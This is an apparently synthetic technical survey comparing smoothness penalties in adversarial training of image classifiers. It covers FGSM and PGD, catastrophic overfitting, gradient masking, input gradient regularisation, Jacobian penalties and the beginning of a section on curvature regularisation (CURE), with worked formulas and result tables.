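# Smoothness penalties in adversarial training: GradAlign, LogitAlign, CURE, input gradient regularisation and consistency losses compared

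## Adversarial training and how single-step training fails

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning classifier to resist inputs altered to fool it. Image classifiers are the usual test case. An attacker with access to a classifier can take a photograph that it labels correctly, change each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, and obtain a wrong label. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training generates such examples throughout training and fits the classifier to their correct labels.

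A smoothness penalty is an extra term in the training loss that discourages the classifier's behaviour from changing abruptly around a training image. GradAlign, LogitAlign, CURE, input gradient regularisation and consistency losses are all smoothness penalties, but they measure abruptness differently. Much of the interest in them comes from a fault in single-step adversarial training, the kind that needs the least compute. The classifier can lose its robustness partway through a run while training appears normal.

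### The objective

A classifier with weights $\theta$ turns an image $x$ into one raw score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and picks the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the correct class $y$ has a probability near one:

$$\ell(x, y; \theta) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

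Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside this objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x + \delta, y; \theta) \Big].$$

The attacker chooses the perturbation $\delta$ to make the loss as large as possible, and the trainer chooses the weights to make that worst-case loss small. The condition $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ means that no colour value in any pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. Colour values run from 0 to 1, and the usual budget on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255. The allowed perturbations form a 3,072-dimensional box, with one dimension for each colour value in the image.

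In practice, each training step searches for a $\delta$ that gives a high loss under the current weights, holds it fixed, and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses when $\delta$ is the worst point. Its assumptions fail for networks built from ReLUs (units that output the larger of their input and zero), though Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily anyway. The procedure is therefore limited by the search for $\delta$, and finding the exact worst point in a deep network is computationally intractable.

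### One step or many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the search cheap by pretending that the loss is linear. Write $g = \nabla_x \ell$ for the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels. Then

$$\ell(x + \delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

Each term involves one coordinate, and the box limits each coordinate separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms one by one. The best choice is $\delta_i = \varepsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and $\delta_i = -\varepsilon$ where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

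$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(g), \qquad \text{predicted rise} = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon \|g\|_1.$$

If the loss is linear throughout the box, no other perturbation does better.

Invisible changes can do so much damage because their effects add up across the inputs. A linear score with $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$ can shift by $\varepsilon m n$. With 3,072 inputs, a budget of 8/255 and an average weight magnitude of 0.01, the shift is about 0.96. Random noise does not shift the score this much because its effects mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST images of handwritten digits with random noise of the full budget, and it still mislabelled 86.2% of FGSM examples. Training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

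Deep networks are not linear across the box, so a stronger attacker takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x + \delta, y; \theta)),\; -\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon\big)$$

with step size $\alpha$, where the clipping puts any coordinate that has left the box back on its edge. PGD-7 takes seven steps. PGD-50-10 takes fifty steps from each of ten random starting points and counts an image as lost if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues launched PGD from 100,000 random starts around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that an attacker using gradients alone will rarely do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with PGD-7, labelled 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8%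 under PGD-20. The last two figures are robust accuracies, and they mean little without the name of the attack.

Every extra step requires another gradient computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, measured 105 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training images) for PGD-7 training and 25 seconds for single-step training on the same hardware. Speed is the only reason to use single-step training, and for years the method looked unworkable. Mądry and colleagues had found that FGSM training gave no robustness to PGD except at small perturbation budgets, where the loss is close enough to linear for one step to suffice.

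Wong and colleagues revived the method with a random start. Their variant, FGSM-RS, draws $\eta$ uniformly from the box, computes the gradient at $x + \eta$, takes one step of size $\alpha$ and clips. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, FGSM training from a zero start ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50-10. A random start with the same step size raised accuracy to 44.01%, and increasing the step size to 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. PGD-7 training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69%. With a step size of 16/255, FGSM-RS accuracy fell back to 0.00%.

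Why does the random start help? Wong and colleagues thought it mattered that training should cover the interior of the box and not just its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by forcing the perturbations in PGD training onto the corners. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% without the change, so the interior points were not doing the work. Their own explanation is that clipping shortens the perturbation. With $d$ pixel values, the expected squared length is

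$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 = d\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}\right).$$

At the recommended $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$ this matches an ordinary FGSM step of about 7/255, and plain FGSM with that step and no randomness did almost as well as FGSM-RS (45.35% against 45.60%, both with early stopping). At $\alpha = 2\varepsilon$ the formula gives the full length $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, the same as FGSM from a zero start, and these are the two settings that ended at zero. In the same experiments, the shorter step raised the largest workable budget only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robustness was gone. Collapse can also still occur if training runs longer. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the random start delayed it from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

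### Catastrophic overfitting, gradient masking and robust overfitting

During single-step training, accuracy under multi-step attacks can suddenly fall to near zero while accuracy under the training attack stays high or rises. Wong and colleagues named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. In one of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also tracked the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its box. It dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so gradients a few grey levels apart were nearly perpendicular. Researchers still dispute whether this loss of linearity causes the collapse or accompanies it.

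In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tracked the collapse more finely than earlier work, saving checkpoints at intervals of tens of batches. Most of the fall in robust accuracy took about 75 batches. The FGSM and PGD directions began to separate 200 to 300 batches before the fall. Accuracy on clean images rose during the collapse, from 73% to 80% in one window, so training appears to be going well to anyone who monitors only clean and FGSM accuracy.

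The training objective permits this outcome. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a network can reach a low loss on FGSM examples either by resisting every perturbation in the box or by having a loss surface that curves so sharply near each image that the gradient there no longer leads to a damaging point. They found that the cosine between single-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.02 in an ImageNet classifier trained with single-step attacks, against 0.13 in the standard version. The average gradient was larger than in the standard network, 0.17 against 0.10, so the surface had not simply gone flat. A small random step before the gradient step made the single-step attack work again.

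They had found a case of gradient masking, which is apparent robustness that rests on gradients useless to the attacker. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines it as the local gradient failing to align usefully with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Catastrophic overfitting happens during training and leaves the network with masked gradients. The masking can even defeat short multi-step attacks. Pan's collapsed network still had 86% robust accuracy under PGD-3, but PGD-10 broke it.

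Masking also turns up in defences that have nothing to do with single-step training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on it; PGD adversarial training did not. They list warning signs, among them a single-step attack that beats an iterative one and a random search that succeeds where gradient attacks fail. The mere scale of the logits can be enough. The input gradient of the cross-entropy is

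$$\nabla_x \ell = -(1 - p_y)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i,$$

and every coefficient in it vanishes as $p_y$ approaches one. Multiplying all logits by a large constant changes no decision, yet it drives the probability of a correctly predicted class towards one and leaves PGD with a gradient of numerical zeros. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where dividing the logits by a constant restored the attack.

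Their remedy for such misleading evaluations is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune:

- APGD on the cross-entropy, a version of PGD that sets its own step size;
- APGD on a ratio of differences between logits, which rescaling cannot change;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

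Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but two of them, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13. Robustness claims for smoothness penalties therefore deserve little weight if they rest on FGSM or a few steps of PGD, since a penalty on gradients could easily produce gradient masking.

Robust overfitting is a slower and more ordinary failure than catastrophic overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD. Test accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robustness on the training images kept improving. A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, which shows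 only on held-out images. Robust overfitting can also occur without catastrophic overfitting. When Rice and colleagues shortened the FGSM step enough to prevent the collapse, robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%, so a penalty that prevents one of these failures may not prevent the other.

### Where smoothness enters

The linear approximation behind FGSM leaves out curvature. The second-order Taylor expansion restores it:

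$$\ell(x + \delta) \approx \ell(x) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Inside the box the linear term can add at most $\varepsilon \|g\|_1$, and the quadratic term at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 \sum_{ij} |H_{ij}|$. A trainer who wants a small worst case must keep both down.

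Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, turned the same expansion into a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Suppose the loss must rise by $c$ before the label changes, and let $\nu$ be the largest eigenvalue of $H$, assumed positive. Their lower bound on the (Euclidean) length of the smallest successful perturbation simplifies to

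$$\|r^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{2c}{\|g\| + \sqrt{\|g\|^2 + 2\nu c}},$$

which shrinks as either the gradient or the curvature grows. One wrinkle is that the logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear in the pixels, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and all the bending happens at the seams between pieces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore measure curvature by comparing gradients at two points a finite distance apart.

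Curvature also matters to single-step training because it can make FGSM miss the worst point. If no component of the gradient changes sign anywhere in the box, moving from any point in the box towards the FGSM corner never lowers the loss, so that corner is the maximum. The gradient can still change in size and, to a limited extent, in direction. Measurements on real networks are consistent with this. At a budget of 4/255, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the same study scored 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD-20. After fine-tuning on adversarial examples had flattened the loss, the scores were 61.0% and 56.9%, so FGSM had become nearly as effective as PGD-20.

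Three toy losses show these effects separately. Each is a function of two input coordinates and gives the change in loss from the unperturbed image at the origin. The perturbation budget is 0.1 per coordinate.

| Toy loss | Formula | Gradient at $(x_1, x_2)$ | Rise under FGSM | Largest rise in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | $5x_1$ | $(5,\ 0)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bend | $x_1 + 4x_1^2$ | $(1 + 8x_1,\ 0)$ | 0.14 | 0.14 |
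| Twist | $x_1 + 20x_1x_2$ | $(1 + 20x_2,\ 20x_1)$ | 0.1 | 0.3 |

On the bend, the gradient changes length but not direction, so FGSM finds the worst-case point and training includes the extra 0.04 of loss from curvature. On the twist, the gradient at the origin is $(1, 0)$. Because the sign of zero is zero, FGSM leaves $x_2$ unchanged and stops at $(0.1, 0)$, where the loss has risen by 0.1. The gradient there is $(1, 2)$, a turn of about 63 degrees, and following it leads to the corner $(0.1, 0.1)$, where the loss has risen by 0.3. PGD reaches that corner in three steps of size 0.05. A trainer who relied on FGSM would rank the twist as the safest of the three losses, although its worst-case rise is more than twice that of the bend.

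Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, give the general rule. For a small step $\alpha$ in direction $v$,

$$1 - \cos\big(g(x),\, g(x + \alpha v)\big) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \left\| \frac{(Hv)_{\perp g}}{\|g\|} \right\|^2,$$

where $(Hv)_{\perp g}$ is the part of $Hv$ at right angles to the gradient. For a step along $x_1$, $Hv$ is $(8, 0)$ on the bend, entirely parallel to the gradient, and $(0, 20)$ on the twist, entirely perpendicular. Some bends do defeat FGSM, namely those strong enough to reverse the gradient inside the box, and collapsed networks seem to contain them. Teymourian and colleagues found that a network trained at 8/255 could look robust to FGSM steps of 6/255 and fail badly at 2/255, which means that the loss rises and then falls again along the attack direction.

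A linear loss is not necessarily robust. The plane is perfectly linear and FGSM measures it exactly, yet it is the most vulnerable of the three. The damage an attacker can do to a linear loss depends on how steep its slope is. This partly reconciles Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who argued that linearity helps. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which counts against the first view as a description of real networks.

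A penalty can constrain any of five quantities. In the notation used here, $g(x)$ is the input gradient at the image $x$, $z(x)$ is the vector of logits, and $\delta$ is a perturbation inside the box. Penalties that contain $g$ generally need double backpropagation, which slows training because the input gradient must itself be differentiated with respect to the weights.

- **Gradient size:** $\|g(x)\|$
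- **Gradient change:** $\|g(x + \delta) - g(x)\|$
- **Linear-fit error:** $|\ell(x + \delta) - \ell(x) - g(x)^\top \delta|$
- **Gradient direction:** $1 - \cos(g(x),\, g(x + \delta))$
- **Outputs:** $\|z(x + \delta) - z(x)\|$, or a distance between the corresponding probabilities

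## Penalising the size of the input gradient (IGR)

Input gradient regularisation, IGR, adds the squared length of the input gradient to the training loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \ell(x, y; \theta) + \lambda \, \|\nabla_x \ell(x, y; \theta)\|_2^2 \Big].$$

Training uses only clean images and runs no attack. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger $\lambda$ makes the loss flatter around the training images but usually lowers clean accuracy.

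The idea is older than adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, used it to improve accuracy on unseen data, reasoning that small changes to an input should not change the output. They had to work out the second round of derivatives by hand, which limited them to very small networks. Several groups later rediscovered the penalty independently. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, applied the cross-entropy version above to adversarial defence.

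### The link to adversarial training

Since the worst perturbation of a linear loss adds $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, the adversarial training objective for such a loss becomes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x + \delta) = \ell(x) + \varepsilon \|g\|_1,$$

an ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general form. An attacker who may move the image by $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm raises a linear loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The $\ell_q$ norm is called the dual of the $\ell_p$ norm. The dual of the box norm $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. Training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, therefore amounts to an $\ell_1$ penalty with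 weight $\varepsilon/2$, to first order.

The same link appears in the weight updates. FGSM training holds the sign vector $s = \text{sign}(g)$ fixed while it differentiates with respect to the weights, so

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell(x + \varepsilon s) \approx \nabla_\theta \big(\ell(x) + \varepsilon\, s^\top g\big) = \nabla_\theta \big(\ell(x) + \varepsilon \|g\|_1\big).$$

A single-step trainer thus gets the effect of an $\ell_1$ gradient penalty without double backpropagation, as long as the loss stays nearly linear.

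The two methods differ at second order. The loss at the FGSM corner is about $\ell + \varepsilon\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 s^\top H s$, and a network can lower this sum by making the last term strongly negative, which produces the rise and fall that Teymourian and colleagues observed. A penalty on the gradient itself does not include this term, so the network cannot lower its loss this way. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained the same ImageNet architecture with both methods. Single-step training with a random start collapsed after epoch 43, and by epoch 57 the network scored 52% under FGSM and 9.78% under PGD-100. The network with the $\ell_1$ gradient penalty did not collapse.

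IGR as usually written penalises the squared $\ell_2$ norm, which is not the dual norm for a box attacker. The two are related by

$$\|g\|_2 \le \|g\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2,$$

and for a CIFAR-10 image $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. A gradient concentrated on one colour value and a gradient spread evenly over all 3,072 can have the same Euclidean length, yet the spread-out one gives the attacker 55 times as much damage. In practice the mismatch seems to matter little. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with each penalty and got almost identical trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability. Their explanation is that the entries of real input gradients behave like uncorrelated noise of equal variance, in which case the two norms are proportional.

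They also found that gradient penalties, FGSM training and PGD training gave equivalent trade-offs, and concluded that adversarial vulnerability is largely a first-order effect. However, their attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3/255. A linear approximation should work at that distance, but it may not work at 8/255, which is about six times larger.

Squaring the norm changes how the penalty spreads its pressure over the training set. The weight gradient of $\|g\|^2$ is proportional to $\|g\|$, so steep images dominate and nearly flat ones hardly count. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derive the square from a different attacker, one who may move any distance but pays $\|v\|^2/2\delta$ for a perturbation $v$. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds $C$, this attacker gains at most

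$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|g\|_*^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\delta}{1 - \delta C},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. The formula requires $\delta C < 1$. When the loss is too curved for the attacker's budget, the bound disappears.

### Loss gradients and logit Jacobians

A trainer can also penalise the derivatives of the logits. These form the logit Jacobian $J$, a matrix with one row per class and one column per pixel value. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, put the cross-entropy gradient from the previous section into matrix form:

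$$g = J^\top (p - y),$$

where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The loss gradient is the Jacobian weighted by the network's current errors. Its length is at most $\sqrt{2}\,(1 - p_y)$ times the norm of $J$, so at a confidence of 0.999 it is below 0.15% of that norm, however sensitive the logits are.

Rescaling the logits, which can defeat PGD, can therefore also lower the IGR penalty without making the network more robust. For two classes, let $m$ be the correct logit minus the wrong one. The gradient then has length $\|\nabla_x m\|/(1 + e^m)$. With $m = 2$ and $\|\nabla_x m\| = 1$, this is 0.12, and multiplying both logits by five reduces it to 0.0002. On images close to the boundary, rescaling has the opposite effect. At $m = 0.1$, it raises the gradient from 0.48 to 1.9. Rescaling therefore lowers the overall penalty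 only when the network already fits most of its training images by a wide margin, as large networks commonly do.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from the same formula. The gradient shrinks with the error probability, so they suggest that ordinary training towards lower error should also help robustness, since crossing a wider margin takes larger logit gradients. That argument works if the margin grows faster than the Jacobian, but purely rescaling the logits makes both grow by the same factor.

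A Jacobian penalty does not fade on confident images. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, penalise the sum of the squared entries of $J$. The exact sum needs a backward pass for each of the $K$ classes, so they estimate it from a random unit vector $v$ in the space of logits:

$$\|J\|_F^2 = K \, \mathbb{E}_v \|J^\top v\|_2^2.$$

Estimating the sum with one random vector per image produced practically the same networks as computing it exactly. Varga and colleagues had earlier used the same estimator to improve clean accuracy. They found that the loss-gradient penalty worked better on MNIST and the logit penalty worked better on reduced CIFAR-10 training sets.

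The Jacobian penalty has the opposite loophole, since dividing all logits by a constant greater than 1 shrinks $J$ without changing any decision. Cross-entropy discourages this because the division also lowers the network's confidence. The penalty also penalises equal shifts in all logits, which don't affect the softmax output.

On MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues used a Jacobian penalty to cut the average Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1 with no loss of clean accuracy. The network was more robust to PGD than one trained on FGSM examples, but those examples had amplitudes of at most 0.01, while the PGD attack could change pixel values by up to 32/255, about 0.125. The result shows only that a Jacobian penalty gives more robustness than very weak adversarial training.

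### What the gradient at one point leaves out

IGR measures the loss surface at the training image and nowhere else. Applied to the three toy losses from the previous section, it gives:

| Toy loss | IGR penalty | Error of the linear fit | Largest rise in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bend | 1 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Twist | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The plane is the most vulnerable, and IGR penalises it most. The bend and the twist get the same penalty, although the twist is twice as vulnerable. Worse mismatches are easy to build. The loss $30x_1^2$ has zero gradient at the origin, so its penalty is zero and FGSM would not move the image, but the loss rises by 0.3 at the edge of the box.

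Finlay and Oberman make the missing part explicit. Let $\omega(\varepsilon)$ be the largest amount by which the loss exceeds its linear approximation within the budget, and suppose the loss must rise by $c$ before the label changes. For a box attacker, their bound says that no allowed perturbation changes the label if

$$c > \varepsilon\|g\|_1 + \omega(\varepsilon).$$

On the toy losses, the right-hand side exactly equals the largest rise. A wide gap $c$, a small gradient and a small linear-fit error thus all contribute to robustness. Fitting the labels widens the gap and IGR shrinks the gradient, but the exact penalty does not directly control the linear-fit error. The bound also accounts for the rescaling loopholes, since a smaller gradient does not improve robustness if the gap shrinks with it.

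Their own implementation does include some curvature. To avoid double backpropagation, they approximate the penalty with a finite difference along the normalised gradient direction $d = g/\|g\|_2$:

$$\|g\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{\ell(x + hd) - \ell(x)}{h}\right)^2 \approx \left(\|g\|_2 + \tfrac{h}{2}\, d^\top H d\right)^2.$$

The approximation error includes the curvature along the gradient, so Finlay and Oberman argue that training also limits $\omega$. On the toy losses with $h = 0.1$, the penalties become 25, 1.96 and 1. The bend is now wrongly penalised more than the twist, because the twist is straight along its own gradient and curves only sideways.

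The probe used in practice was also very short. Finlay and Oberman set $h = 0.01$, measured as Euclidean length over the whole image, while an FGSM step of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 1.74, more than 170 times as far. Their networks still became straighter at long range, with the estimated $\omega$ at Euclidean distance 1 falling from 3.13 to 0.05, about the level of PGD training. The finite-difference error may not explain this, because Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the exact gradient and the average Hessian norm at clean images still fell from about a million to 0.79. It is not obvious why penalising the gradient at isolated points should flatten the region around them. Varga and colleagues worried that a network could satisfy the penalty purely locally, but in their experiments stochastic gradient descent did not find such solutions. However, they judged this by clean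 accuracy, which is a much easier test than an adversarial attack.

### Results on small images

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested IGR on three sets of small images, containing MNIST digits, house numbers and letters in assorted typefaces. They compared it with FGSM training and with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. IGR networks were the most robust to strong FGSM examples made for other networks. But they seemed vulnerable to examples made for them, which also fooled every other network. On house numbers, combining IGR with FGSM training gave the best results against FGSM examples, whether these were made for the network being tested or for another.

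The distilled networks were a clear case of gradient masking. Their input gradients were so small that they vanished numerically, so FGSM returned the original image. Perturbations generated on another network still fooled them, which showed that the small gradients had not made them robust.

Ross and Doshi-Velez also asked 11 people to label images altered by stronger, iterative attacks. For MNIST images made to fool the IGR network, people chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% for images made to fool an undefended network. This suggests that fooling the IGR network more often required changing the digit itself, but the sample was small, and the study doesn't report accuracy under PGD with a fixed perturbation budget.

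The evaluation by Finlay and Oberman was more demanding. They attacked 1,000 images with four methods, including a gradient-free one, and kept the best attack on each image. For box attacks they replaced the $\ell_2$ norm with the squared $\ell_1$ norm. Their error rates on CIFAR-10, converted to accuracies, are:

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% |
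| PGD-7 at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% |
| PGD-7 at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% |

At 2/255 the stronger penalty comes within two points of adversarial training. At 8/255 it trails by 12.7 points but has much better clean accuracy. Finlay and Oberman report a deficit of about five percent, but at 8/255 that figure fits only the network trained for the smaller budget. One would expect the gap to widen in this way with a first-order method. On ImageNet, their penalised network had a top-5 error of 95.9% at 8/255.

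The bound is also not a guarantee in practice, because nobody can compute $\omega$ exactly for a deep network. Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling. For the $\lambda = 1$ network, the estimated bound on error at 8/255 was 55.3%, but attacks raised the error to 58.7%.

### ImageNet and smooth activations

By 2019 the evidence made IGR look like a cheap but clearly inferior substitute for adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues challenged that view with a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, on ImageNet. Their loss was

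$$0.8\,\ell + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\|g\|_1, \qquad \varepsilon = \tfrac{4}{255},$$

where $\sigma = 0.225$ converts the budget to the network's rescaled pixel values. This is the dual norm rather than the squared $\ell_2$ norm, computed with exact double backpropagation. Dividing through by 0.8 shows that it amounts to first-order adversarial training at a budget of 6/255. Both networks below started from a pretrained classifier, and the robust accuracies are under AutoAttack.

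| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| PGD-3 at 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalised network reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training without training on perturbed images. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

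The checks suggest that gradient masking does not explain the measured robustness. The AutoAttack figures include the gradient-free Square Attack, and doubling the iterations of the other attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points. Under PGD-100, accuracy was 63.59% on examples transferred from the adversarially trained network and 54% on examples from direct attacks. If gradients were masked, the transferred examples would be expected to lower accuracy more than the direct ones.

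The two networks differ away from the data. At clean images, both had an average gradient length of 0.31, and their average Hessian norms were 0.79 and 0.75. Along the path to an adversarial example, the gradient and the curvature rose faster in the penalised network, and its average linear-fit error within the budget was more than twice as large. The toy losses showed the same weakness, which lowers accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 by about 4.5 points. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the gradient penalty at adversarial images, accuracy rose to 56.49%, slightly above plain adversarial training.

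They attribute the success to smooth activation functions. Swin uses GELU, a rounded relative of the ReLU. To test the explanation, they swapped the ReLUs in a pretrained ResNet-50 for GELU or SiLU, another smooth function, fine-tuned briefly and then trained each version both ways. Clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 were:

| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: robust | PGD-3 training: clean | PGD-3 training: robust |
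|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

The choice of activation function strongly affects the gradient penalty but hardly matters for adversarial training, probably because the penalty is hard to optimise in ReLU networks. The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so the Jacobian changes only in jumps. As Varga and colleagues pointed out, a Jacobian penalty therefore provides no gradient for training the biases, which determine where units switch.

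Gradient penalties do not always fail on ReLU networks. Varga and colleagues noticed no trouble in training theirs, and Finlay and Oberman used ReLUs in all their CIFAR-10 networks. The trouble may start only at high penalty weights, or a finite difference may cross enough boundaries between linear regions to restore a signal. Training is delicate even with smooth activations. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that it crashed without an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate.

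They also ran the method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where it reached 39.60% under AutoAttack, against 42.05% for adversarial training. The gap would probably be wider against a stronger baseline. This one was trained with three PGD steps at a listed budget of 4/255 and scored 48.85% under PGD-50 with five restarts, below the 50.69% that Wong and colleagues got from PGD-7 under a similar attack. The ImageNet comparison is better evidence, but it covers only half the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

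Later work suggests that smoother activations are not always better. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that adversarial training works best when the largest second derivative of the activation function is between 4 and 10. That maximum is about 0.8 for GELU and 0.5 for SiLU, so the best activation in that study is sharper than either, though still smoother than a ReLU. It is not known whether the same range suits a gradient penalty, which depends on smoothness far more than adversarial training does.

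A method that uses no input gradients has the same limit on distance. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the attack with a penalty on a few sensitive directions, which it identifies from the units active at the clean image. For inputs with 784 dimensions, seven directions account for roughly two thirds of the adversarial effect. This description fails once a perturbation switches many units on or off, and multi-step adversarial training performs much better at large perturbation budgets.

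## Penalising curvature (CURE)

IGR penalises the size of the gradient at the training image. CURE, short for curvature regularisation, instead penalises how much the gradient changes between the training image and the edge of the box. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had noticed that adversarial training flattens the loss surface around the data, and they designed CURE partly to test whether this flattening causes the robustness. If a penalty that only flattens the surface also makes a network robust, flattening is probably part of the cause.

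### Adversarial training and the Hessian

Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. (2019) trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional classifier, normally on CIFAR-10 or on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They then fine-tuned it on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Before and after fine-tuning, they estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian $H$ at 100 test images. Each eigenvalue gives the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. In the normally trained networks, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were close to zero, and fine-tuning sharply reduced the large ones.

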